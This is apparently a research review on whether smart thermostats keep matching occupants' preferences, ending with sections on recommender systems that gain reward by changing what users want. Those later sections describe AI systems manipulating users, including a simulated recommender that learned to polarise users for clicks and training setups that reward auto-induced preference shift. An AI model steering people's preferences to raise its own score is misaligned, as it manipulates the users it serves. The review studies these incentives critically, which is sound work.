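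People with steady lives rarely face this problem. Of the 17 people whose opinions of the Nest's learning Yang and Newman list, nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of those kept a regular schedule or a constant temperature. The other eight found that it didn't work well, and people who adjusted the temperature to suit changing situations tended to have more trouble. So the learning worked best for people with the most predictable needs. A simple timer might have served many of them if they had been able to program it, but Mozer points out that people find even simple timed thermostats very difficult to set.

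Up to ten people used the workshop in the Lausanne building at irregular times, for computer work, reading and precise manual work, which all need different light. When someone switched off the lights on leaving and someone else walked in straight afterwards, the system registered the room as continuously occupied and misread the switch-off as a wish for less light. As a result, its target light level drifted too low. Guillemin concluded that learning systems probably don't suit workshops, libraries, corridors or other places with irregular users.

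### Would more sensors help?

Some failures came from missing information that a designer could supply. The learning thermostats in the British trial used only the price and the chosen temperature. One woman came home to a house that was much too warm, because energy was cheap and she had liked it warm at that price before. Another participant wanted a cooler house at night whatever the price. Adding the time of day would probably have helped both, and they were the only participants who complained of this.

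The Nest's motion sensor made similar mistakes. One man was working at home when he noticed that the temperature had risen to about 80°F (27°C), because the Nest had registered the house as empty. He turned the feature off, but then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure that it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, the Nest wasted energy because it didn't detect that everyone had left. More accurate occupancy detection would clearly help in these cases.

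Yang and Newman accept that the Nest left out things that would have been fairly easy to measure, including who was at home, how active they were and how sunny it was. But they argue that no number of sensors would be enough, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some routines are unstable, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. The occupants, though, know that someone is pregnant or that five people are coming to dinner in an hour.

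This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it is stronger for some cases than others. Software that could read the family's calendar might have determined when the daughter was arriving and leaving, which the Nest couldn't. It would still have had to infer that she would want the house cooler. Her parents knew because she was there to tell them, but they had no convenient way to enter that information into the thermostat.

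### How people adapted to the thermostat

Most of the people Yang and Newman interviewed kept their thermostat's learning feature switched on, even if it disappointed them. Several deleted changes they didn't want from the schedule. One man played with his new thermostat constantly in the first week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it, started again, and from then on changed the temperature at most three times a day so the thermostat would have less to memorise. Months later he deleted some temporary changes it had stored, and it seemed to stop learning altogether, which he thought was probably his own fault.

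Another man set the schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family. He believed they made the house unnecessarily warm or cold and forgot to adjust the temperature when they went out. The schedule therefore followed his judgement about what the household should want.

These people had changed their behaviour, though not necessarily their preferences. That makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who limits their adjustments to steer what the thermostat learns may spend an evening too cold, and the thermostat would then have less evidence of their discomfort even though they were just as uncomfortable. People's adjustments also depended on what they believed the thermostat was learning, which they were often unsure about. One man wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and how it would interpret changes made by the two people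 he lived with.

### Three proposals for the gap that remains

Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*. The thermostat would still learn from people's adjustments, but people could mark any that it should ignore. One extra tap would have solved the problem of the visiting daughter. Yang and Newman acknowledge that people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception. It may be easier to tell afterwards, but it isn't clear when a thermostat should prompt them.

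The British thermostats had a simple version of this, a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned. Some people used it as intended, on unusually cold mornings. Others pressed it whenever energy was cheap because they wanted more heat then. The learning thermostats were supposed to pick up that kind of preference, so using the button this way on one of them hid useful evidence. The button also could only add heat, so it could not have helped a family with a guest who liked a cool house.

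Their second proposal, *incidental intelligibility*, is to explain the system a little at a time while people are using it for something else. Someone who turns the temperature down might see a message on the display that the thermostat will use the same setting tomorrow. Yang and Newman prefer this to a separate explanation because people rarely want to understand a thermostat until something goes wrong.

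The British trial gives this idea some support. Some users thought their thermostat was learning the times and days when they changed the temperature, when it was learning how they responded to prices. This mistake was more common with the indirect version, which was designed to hide the complexity of the learning. An antiques dealer with the direct version described the learning more accurately than two computer science doctoral students with the indirect one. The groups were small, but a technical education evidently didn't make up for a design that hid the learning.

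*Constrained engagement* means asking for people's attention only occasionally, since a home may one day contain dozens of devices that need it. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got this right. Any energy savings they saw seemed to come from people paying attention, not from the automation. One man looked at his energy history and saw the air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the temperature by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. He didn't mind being slightly less comfortable because he had made the decision himself. But people's interest faded once they had settled into a schedule, so a design that relies on their attention may work less well in the second year than in the first month.

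Yang and Newman studied the first version of the Nest and didn't test any of these proposals. The fourth-generation Nest can also use a phone's location, which may reduce its mistakes about who is at home. It has the approval mode mentioned earlier too. With approval switched on, the man with the visiting daughter could have rejected the cooler daily setting when the thermostat suggested it. If he had let the thermostat make changes automatically, he could have had the same trouble as in 2012.

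The people in the study were also better placed than most to deal with such a device. They were fairly affluent, and many worked with software. The first Nest cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. In 18 of the 19 households, a man was mainly in charge of it. Yang and Newman noticed that others in the home were often less interested, and many used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat. If the thermostat in Ruth's house sent approval requests to Tom's phone, she could spend all day with a schedule that he had accepted from his office.

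## Does home automation keep matching what people want over months and years?

Most studies of learning homes covered a few dozen people for a few weeks or months. Economists have run larger, randomised experiments on smart thermostats, and some thermostats have sent back records for nine years. But these researchers mostly measured energy use and manual adjustments, which are only indirect evidence of whether people like the temperature.

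### Almost no savings in California

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,385 households in northern and central California. Recruiters signed up homeowners at malls, markets and festivals. Half the households, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and about 73% of them ended up with one. The other half kept their old thermostats. The energy data cover 18 months, from July 2012 to December 2013.

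This thermostat followed schedules that users wrote, rather than learning their preferences, and users could change the temperature from a phone. The software showed them how their settings compared with those of similar households. If someone temporarily chose a temperature that used less energy, it offered to make the change permanent.

Engineers predicted that homes like these would save 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The thermostat cut electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.70%, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The gas result is fairly strong evidence against the engineers' prediction, because a 4.0% saving is almost three standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) from the estimate. The electricity result is much weaker evidence, because its standard error is about 1.9% of average use, so the experiment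 could easily have missed a real saving of 1.3%. Brandon and colleagues write that they can also reject the electricity prediction with their fullest model, which is hard to reconcile with such a large standard error.

To find out why the savings didn't appear, the researchers examined logs ending in January 2013 from 372 of the homes. Nearly everyone wrote a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and the schedules were energy-efficient, averaging about 64°F (18°C) for heating and 79°F (26°C) for cooling. People then overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, mostly in ways that used more energy. A schedule is close to a stated preference because people write it in advance, when they may not be cold, while overrides show what they choose when they are cold.

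For a few households, these overrides were a sensible way to use the thermostat rather than a complaint. They set the heating to about 55°F (13°C) every morning, which practically turned it off, and turned it up by hand at a different time each afternoon or evening. They probably knew when they would leave but not when they would be back.

The overrides may not fully explain the missing savings either. Households that overrode less often than the median showed no clear saving compared with the control group, though the tenth that overrode most used about 32% more gas. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as cause and effect. A family with a new baby, for example, might turn up the heating more often and burn more gas with any thermostat.

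The engineers aimed to save energy, but a house that used the same amount of gas might still have suited its occupants better than before if it was warm when they felt cold. Brandon and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no temperature settings from the control homes, but they suggest that people may value smart thermostats for something other than savings.

### Large cuts in Ontario

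*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied households in Ontario that already owned Ecobee smart thermostats. Most people in the province pay more for electricity when demand is high, and on summer weekdays the price is highest from 11 am to 5 pm. In August 2019, Ecobee encouraged 1,319 of the 2,133 households, chosen at random, to switch on a software package called Eco+. One of its features cools the house slightly before the price rises and then lets it get warmer.

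A slider from 1 to 5 controls how strongly the feature acts. At 1 it does nothing, and higher settings cool the home more beforehand and let the temperature rise more afterwards. If the owner has scheduled 72°F for the afternoon, the feature may raise the target by one to four degrees. The app asks people to choose a position during setup, with the slider already at 4.

Only 367 of the encouraged households activated the feature, largely because many of those that enrolled didn't enter their electricity company or tariff. In homes where the encouragement led to activation, the target temperature rose by about 1.7°F (0.9°C) during the expensive hours, and air conditioners ran for 88% less time. This saved each household 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

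Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort for each hour as

$$\text{discomfort} = M \times \text{average of } |T - T^*|$$

Here T is the actual indoor temperature, and T* is the household's average target for the same hour and weekday in July 2019, before the experiment. M is 1 if a motion sensor detected anyone during the hour and 0 otherwise. During the expensive hours, discomfort rose by 0.20 to 0.25°F on average, or a little over 0.1°C.

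This average is small, but households differed widely. Blonz and colleagues split them into three equal groups by how much daytime movement the sensors had detected in July. In the group most often at home, discomfort between 7 am and 7 pm rose by 0.5 to 0.6°F. Air conditioner use fell by about the same amount in all three groups, but the other two had no measurable increase in discomfort. People in those groups were out more often, so they saved money without noticing the heat.

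This result follows partly from the formula, as Blonz and colleagues acknowledge, because the formula counts no discomfort in an empty house. That assumption is reasonable, but the formula relies on motion to tell whether anyone is home, and motion is an imperfect sign of presence. If Ruth, the grandmother in the invented household, fell asleep in her chair for an hour, the formula would treat her as absent.

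The formula also assumes that people's preferred temperatures stayed as they were in July, which is plausible for an experiment that ended on 30 September. But if people had come to like warmer afternoons, the formula would still have counted the warmth as discomfort, so it couldn't have detected an induced preference shift.

### Why did the results differ?

The California experiment compared a smart thermostat with whatever people had before, while the Ontario experiment tested an added feature among people who already had a smart thermostat. Californians saved energy only if they set an efficient schedule and kept to it. The Ontario software raised the temperature automatically, so people saved energy without having to do anything.

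In another field experiment, *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that households with fully automated systems cut their electricity use five times as much as households that had to take any action. Smart technology made no difference if people still had to do something themselves. However, the researchers randomised when households faced peak events, not which programme they were in, so part of the gap could reflect who joined which programme.

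Prices may also have mattered. More than 90% of the Californian households paid rates based on how much energy they used rather than when they used it, so they had less reason to put up with a hot afternoon. But prices alone didn't produce the cut, because the control households in Ontario faced the same hourly prices and had the same thermostats, yet ran their air conditioners much more.

Weak evidence from California suggests that people respond to a good reason to save power. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power, the smart thermostats cut electricity use by an estimated 4.0%. But similar alerts from the grid operator had no clear effect, and Brandon and colleagues tested so many subsets of the data that some differences would probably appear by chance.

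Blonz and colleagues describe the Californian thermostats as first-generation devices. Brandon and colleagues reply, in effect, that theirs had all the core features of later models. Neither experiment compared old devices with new ones, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The small size of the change is another plausible explanation. The Ontario feature moved the target by less than 2°F on average, and the house took about three hours to warm up enough to cause discomfort. In *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a thesis on 1,400 single-occupant homes, people took a median of 15 minutes to respond to an 8°F change and 30 minutes to respond to a 2°F change. These figures don't show how many people responded, but they fit the idea that people react less to small changes.

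How much control people had is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the Californians could set every hour of the week and still kept overriding schedules they had written.

The two override rates also aren't comparable. Brandon and colleagues counted changes at any hour and in either direction. Blonz and colleagues counted only manual changes to a cooler temperature between 11 am and 5 pm, and found them on about 5% of summer days. To isolate reactions to the feature, they left out days when a manual setting was already in force at 10 am. But before the experiment, manual settings were in force for an average of about 20 minutes of every daytime hour. Someone who set the temperature by hand at breakfast and left it there all day wouldn't be counted as overriding.

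### What does silence mean?

In *demand response* programmes, electricity companies adjust customers' thermostats for a few hours when power is scarce, and less power is saved when a customer overrides the change. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) found an override rate of 12.9% in data from 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. The average event began around 3 pm and lasted three hours.

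The other 87% were not necessarily satisfied, because an override depends both on how hot someone is and on how readily they use the controls. In the Ontario data, the gap between the actual and the preferred temperature rose steeply in the minutes before an override. But the 2021 study also found that the override rate depended on how often people normally changed their settings. Similarly, *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) identifies a history of overrides as a critical predictor of how people respond to later events.

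We can work out how much silence should change our minds. Let u be the share of people who are too hot during an event, a the chance that someone who is too hot overrides, and b the chance that someone who is comfortable does so anyway. Then

$$\text{chance that a silent person is too hot} = \frac{u(1-a)}{u(1-a) + (1-u)(1-b)}$$

Suppose that 30% of people are too hot. Among people like Ana, who adjusts the thermostat often, 60% of those who are too hot override the automatic setting, as do 5% of those who are comfortable. If Ana doesn't override it, the chance that she is too hot falls from 30% to about 15%. Among people like Ruth, who rarely touches the thermostat, only 10% of those who are too hot override, as do 1% of those who are comfortable. If Ruth doesn't override, the chance that she is too hot falls only to 28%. Ten events in a row without an override would be better evidence, but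 only if she could have overridden the setting each time.

People may also decide to put up with discomfort. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025) studied a heatwave in California when the state sent an emergency alert to people's phones. The alert led people to override automatic adjustments less often, and the adjustments became three times as effective at reducing demand. People were presumably just as hot but more willing to bear it. That willingness is a real preference, but it might not last beyond the emergency. Anderson and colleagues found that people quickly got used to ordinary requests to save power and stopped responding to them.

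Others leave the programme. Chandrasekharan Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues found in *Assessing Thermal Comfort and Participation in Residential Demand Flexibility Programs* (2025) that delayed temperature changes during and after events affected people's comfort and their willingness to keep taking part. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that drop-out rates are still high. Departures can make a programme look better than it is. If 130 of 1,000 households override every event, the override rate is 13%. If 70 of those 130 then leave, the rate drops to about 6.5% (60 of 930), although nobody who stayed is any more comfortable.

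### Did people in Ontario choose their setting?

Blonz and colleagues argue that their results reflect more than default bias, the tendency to stay with whatever setting a product starts with. They point out that 1,649 of the 2,133 households overrode their thermostats at some point, so overriding wasn't too much trouble. When people with the feature overrode their thermostats, they cancelled the feature's effect on the target temperature almost exactly. They did this on few days, which suggests that the rest of the time the saving was worth the heat to them.

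The slider records provide some further support. In January 2020, 72% of the 1,151 households had the slider at the position they had first chosen. Of the 318 that had moved it, 55% moved it towards comfort and 45% towards savings. Only 76 households turned it down to 1 later, while another 100 had chosen 1 at setup. If the heat had been hard to bear, we would expect a clearer movement towards comfort.

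These records are weaker evidence of lasting comfort than they appear. The total of 1,151 households seems to include about 700 that enrolled in Eco+ but never activated the time-of-use feature. Their thermostats never let the house get warmer on afternoons when electricity was expensive, so they had no such change to react to. The feature was also idle from October, when people stopped using their air conditioning, so the stable sliders in the last few months are little evidence of comfort.

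Overriding is also easier than changing the slider. Someone who feels hot only has to turn the temperature down. To move the slider, they have to realise that Eco+ caused the heat and then find the setting. Everyone's slider started at 4, and the average stayed just below that. The overrides show that people could object to one hot afternoon, but not that they had considered and accepted the whole arrangement.

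Ecobee could have tested this by starting half the households at 2 and half at 4. If both groups had ended up around 3, people would have been choosing their own level. If they had stayed near 2 and 4, their level would have depended mostly on the default.

### Nine years with the factory schedules

The Ontario experiment covered part of one summer. For *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. They grouped households mainly by the names of their schedules. The thermostat comes with schedules named Home, Sleep and Away, and owners can add others, such as "yoga" or "beforesolar".

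The largest group of households (63.4%) kept to the three factory schedules, and their temperatures hardly differed between them, with medians of about 72°F (22°C) for Home, 71°F for Away and 70°F for Sleep. Their settings didn't drift from year to year and showed no detectable response to the pandemic in 2020, when many people began spending their days at home. Méndez and colleagues conclude that these households set up the thermostat at installation and never went back to it.

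A separate group of 40 households kept the three factory schedule names but apparently chose their own temperatures, heating their homes to about 65°F for Home, 60°F for Sleep and 58°F for Away. Another 29.5% of households added their own schedules over the years, including some for solar power and electricity prices. The same hardware can therefore adapt as its users change, at least if they are willing to adjust the settings themselves.

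The lack of a response to the pandemic doesn't show that people were neglecting a bad schedule. If a house is at 71°F when its owner is out and 72°F when she is in, she has little reason to change anything when she starts working from home. Homes that used to get much warmer or colder during the day would be a better test.

How the researchers chose homes probably also made the settings look more stable. They removed thermostats with changes of ownership or inconsistent records, and favoured those with the longest and most complete data. They also averaged the settings over time across each group, so opposite changes in different households could cancel out. People who donate their thermostat data also tend to have higher incomes and newer, larger homes.

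### Contentment, inattention or lack of skill

Méndez and colleagues can't tell from their data why the settings didn't change. They suggest that people may have been satisfied, may have had nothing to remind them that the schedule could be better, or may have found the controls too difficult. In the last two cases, some homes could be in *lock-in*, with the thermostat still set to a preference from 2017.

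A follow-up to the first Nest study provides some evidence for inattention. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households after they had owned the thermostat for 12 to 21 months. In the first few months, many users had adjusted it often and looked for ways to save energy. Later they interacted with it less and settled into patterns that missed chances to save. Many had used the controls actively at first, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the change. But users who missed savings weren't necessarily uncomfortable, and some may have stopped making adjustments because they had found settings they liked.

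Yang and colleagues also collected diaries from 16 people with conventional thermostats. One woman usually turned the heating up from 64°F to 70°F when she came home in winter. She once forgot to do this, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She wrote in her diary that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they recognise. If he had said nothing, the thermostat's record would have shown no more sign of discomfort at 64°F than at 70°F.

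Another participant often had to wait up to two hours for his house to cool down. His thermostat had a button marked PRG, which he guessed was for programming, but he had never worked out how to use it. He blamed his laziness, so even in one person it can be hard to tell inattention from lack of skill.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. A company could send some households a reminder to review their schedule, send others the same reminder with an offer of a technician's help, and send the rest nothing.

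| Main reason for the unchanged schedule | After a reminder | After a reminder with help |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Few people change it | Few people change it |
| Inattention | Many people change it | Many people change it |
| Lack of skill | Few people change it | Many people change it |

The results would need careful interpretation, because people might accept a technician's suggestion out of politeness. Households that had got used to the factory temperatures would also look content, like Ruth's family in March.

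Méndez and colleagues recommend that manufacturers change the factory schedules to suit the electricity grid, and that utilities control thermostats directly unless customers opt out. They estimate that the first change alone could reach about 2.2 million Californian households. If people are content with the current schedules, the new ones could take away something they like. If people are inattentive or can't use the controls, they would probably keep the new schedules whether those suited them better or worse. A low override rate after the switch therefore wouldn't show whether the new schedules suited people better.

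## When does a system gain by changing what its user wants?

The thermostat in Ruth's house gained nothing when the family got used to 19°C, but some systems score higher on their objectives if the user changes. Suppose a video service tries to maximize the total time Maya spends watching each evening, and fans of gaming streams watch for longer than fans of cooking videos. The service can raise its total by finding better cooking videos or by turning Maya into a gaming fan. The model by Carroll and colleagues shows when changing the user raises a system's score, and other researchers have trained simulated recommenders to see whether they learn to change users.

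### A model in which the user can change

Work on reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. One fixed reward function scores every step. In the *dynamic-reward model* (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues, the user can change as well as the world. The model has five parts:

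$$\langle\, S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \,\rangle$$

S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of states the user's mind can be in. The reward function R_θ gives the scores the user would award while in state of mind θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′, so one action can change either or both.

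A user can also score events that happen when they are in a different state of mind. In October, Ruth can score a winter at 19°C that ends with her contented, and in March she may score the same winter much higher. A designer could treat the user's state of mind as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once the designer has decided which scores to use when they conflict, but their proof doesn't show how to decide.

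To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. The model therefore assumes that the system can always do nothing, and it takes the path the user's preferences would then follow as the natural one. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the possible paths:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \text{policy}) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \text{do nothing})$$

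H is the planning horizon, the number of steps the system counts. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it moves the user off the natural path.

It isn't always clear what doing nothing would mean. We can imagine Ruth's house without the new thermostat, but a feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

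### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original self. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, even in a future where he has come to believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100.

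Suppose the system's objective is to maximise *real-time reward*, the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each moment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The subscript θ_t means that Bob scores each step using the preferences he has at that step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, the totals are as follows.

| Step | Who Bob is at the time | His score at the time | Running total | Running total by the original Bob's scores |
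|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | His original self | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | A conspiracy theorist | +100 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | A conspiracy theorist | +100 | +100 | −300 |

Whether +100 is a good result depends on what doing nothing would have earned. In the appendix, Carroll and colleagues retell the example with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. They describe the two examples as mathematically identical. In Diana's version, doing nothing earns 10 a step by her original self's standards. At that rate, doing nothing beats influence 20 to 0 over two steps but loses 30 to 100 over three. One of the appendix's tables seems to give doing nothing a value of 0 in Bob's case, which would make two steps a tie and still leave influence ahead at three.

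A system can gain by changing what its user wants when its reward is added up over time and each step is scored by the user's preferences at that step, because an early change in those preferences can raise the later scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to this "real-time reward", because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A system that learns which recommendations lead to more clicks later will also learn, in effect, which ones change the user into someone who clicks more.

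Real-time reward can even favour a change that the user opposes both before and after it. In another of their examples, the original user gives the system 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them, while the changed user gives it 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Three steps of doing nothing earn 15, but influencing the user twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed user scores both actions higher.

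A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the scores correctly measure how good each moment is for Bob, the changed life is better for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this rests on two contested assumptions: that the original Bob and the later Bob score on the same scale, and that the value of a life is the sum of its moments. Another reply is that the original Bob should have objected more strongly, since he knew the system would run for a long time. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

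### When influence is the best policy

In Bob's case, if doing nothing is worth 10 at each step, the system loses 110 at the first step by using influence, because it gets −100 instead of +10. It then gains 90 at each later step. Over H steps, influence therefore gives a higher total when 90 × (H − 1) is more than 110, which requires at least three steps.

The paper's Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to a wider class of cases. It assumes that the world has finitely many states, that nothing happens by chance, and that the user has only two possible states of mind. The user starts in the original one and changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. The change is permanent. Now compare the average real-time reward per step over an endless run:

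$$\bar r(\text{some policy, after the change}) - \bar r(\text{best policy that never causes it}) > \varepsilon > 0$$

If this holds and the planning horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the user. The proof is close to the arithmetic for Bob. Reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost on the way is fixed too. The gain grows with every step afterwards and eventually exceeds that loss.

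Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his original self when the system does nothing. Real people can also change back, and usually in more than two ways. The theorem is about the best policies, so it doesn't show that a system in training will find one. It also doesn't show that the influence is bad. A tutoring program would meet the same condition if pupils who had come to love mathematics scored their lessons more highly.

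### Would planning less far ahead help?

If a long horizon lets a system gain by influencing its user, a natural remedy is to shorten the horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that this can work for two reasons. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system can't carry out a ten-step plan in training if its horizon is only five steps. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for later gains to make up for what the system loses while changing the user.

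Suppose Ruth's thermostat had a different objective, which was to minimize a total cost of €2 for each day it heats the house to 21°C instead of 19°C and €5 for each override. At 19°C, Ruth overrides it once a day for twenty days and then gets used to the temperature. If we ignore the extra heating after each override, a thermostat that plans one day ahead compares €5 for an override with €2 for heating, so it heats to 21°C. A thermostat that plans 150 days ahead compares €100 for overrides with €300 for heating, so it leaves her cold until she gets used to 19°C. The two choices cost the same over 50 days.

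However, a system with a short horizon can also fail to account for the long-term losses its influence causes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader is worth 5 when shown a news story and 8 when shown clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader stops trusting the feed and is worth only 2 a step. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait because 8 is more than 5.

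With a horizon of two steps, showing clickbait now yields 8 + 2 = 10, while showing news now and clickbait next yields 5 + 8 = 13. The system therefore shows news, and if it replans at each step, it always shows news. If it instead plans towards a fixed end date, it shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because it counts nothing after that.

Which horizons favour influence can therefore depend on the details. In one example from the appendix, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. Influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and the reward falls by 1 each step after that, as if a novelty were wearing off. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, it is best exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

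When a system can influence people in several ways, no planning horizon is obviously safe. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait. But they point out that a longer horizon could also give the system a reason to get people addicted, because the gains from addiction take longer to appear.

### Short-sighted systems that act as if they planned

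It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 chose each video by how long it predicted the viewing session would last. Session length also depends on later recommendations, so the system may be less short-sighted than choosing one video at a time suggests. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on data from the system's latest version, its choices take better account of the recommendations that will follow. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, that conditions keep changing, and that companies also filter and reorder the results.

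In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how short-sighted learners come to behave this way. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its data. A recommender that has to predict clicks can cause it by changing people's interests, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

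In one of their tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, against its own previous move. The program earns these rewards.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns a program half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but one point less at the next. Krueger and colleagues set the programs to count only the immediate reward, so a program should always defect. One that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, as a recommender does when it changes its users for later gain.

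Ordinary learning programs almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though the rewards were the same. A copy that cooperates on one move tends to have cooperated on the previous move too, so it scores better than the defectors, and training copies it.

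Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs without any population. In those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeats its last move, so it mostly receives −½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. This can hide the half point that defecting gains.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a topic to a type of user always increased that type's interest in it, and how often each type used the site depended on how interesting it found the top article. These shifts were therefore built in, and the experiment tested only whether the training method made them larger. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall.

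The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. The result also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of user, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did.

Rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited a different program, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work on the simulated news site. A company could therefore switch to a training method that makes a recommender more accurate, leave the objective unchanged, and unintentionally gain more influence over users.

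### A recommender that polarised its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a political feed where it was less obvious how the system could gain by influencing its users. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The five simulated users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. The "strong left" user, for instance, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources.

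Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged above 1, up to a limit of 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

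By rough arithmetic, a system that shows the "strong left" user only left-wing posts would average 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 10%, showing seven of them first brings that chance to the 75% limit. The system would then average 0.7 clicks from those seven posts and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing posts that follow, or about 18 in total. A system that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show the right-wing posts.

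The researchers trained the system with Q-learning and found a similar pattern. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, then showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. For the centrist, whose preferences couldn't change in this simulation, it recommended what the user already liked. It also used the strategy on four users who weren't in its training.

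This is good evidence that a standard learning method can find an indirect way to gain from influencing users. It isn't evidence that real feeds polarise people this way, because in the simulation opposing posts never changed anyone's mind in the other direction and nobody left the site out of annoyance.

The strategy may not have gained much either. A simple rule that recommended the first ten posts at random, then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system kept learning the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one would have done nearly as well. But about a third of the simple rule's random posts would also have come from the opposing side, so it polarised users slightly by accident. The comparison doesn't show how much the system would have earned without any polarisation.

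### Incentive, behaviour and intention

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, even the thermostat in Ruth's house has an influence incentive, because its best policy changed what the family wanted, although it gained nothing from the change. They deliberately include such side effects because they doubt that these are reliably harmless.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower definition, in which changing the user must itself help the system earn reward. In the feed they describe, a recommendation changes the user's interests, the new interests lead to more clicks, and the clicks earn reward. Ruth's formula has no such chain, but the thermostat that planned 150 days ahead does, because it saves money once she stops overriding it.

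Both definitions describe what an objective rewards. To test whether a system has learned to act on the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies ever differ, the system exploits its influence. They compared their own system with simpler rules instead, but its polarisation strategy is hard to explain unless it was exploiting its influence. A left-wing user was four times as likely to click on a left-wing post, yet the system kept showing that user right-wing posts after it had learned this.

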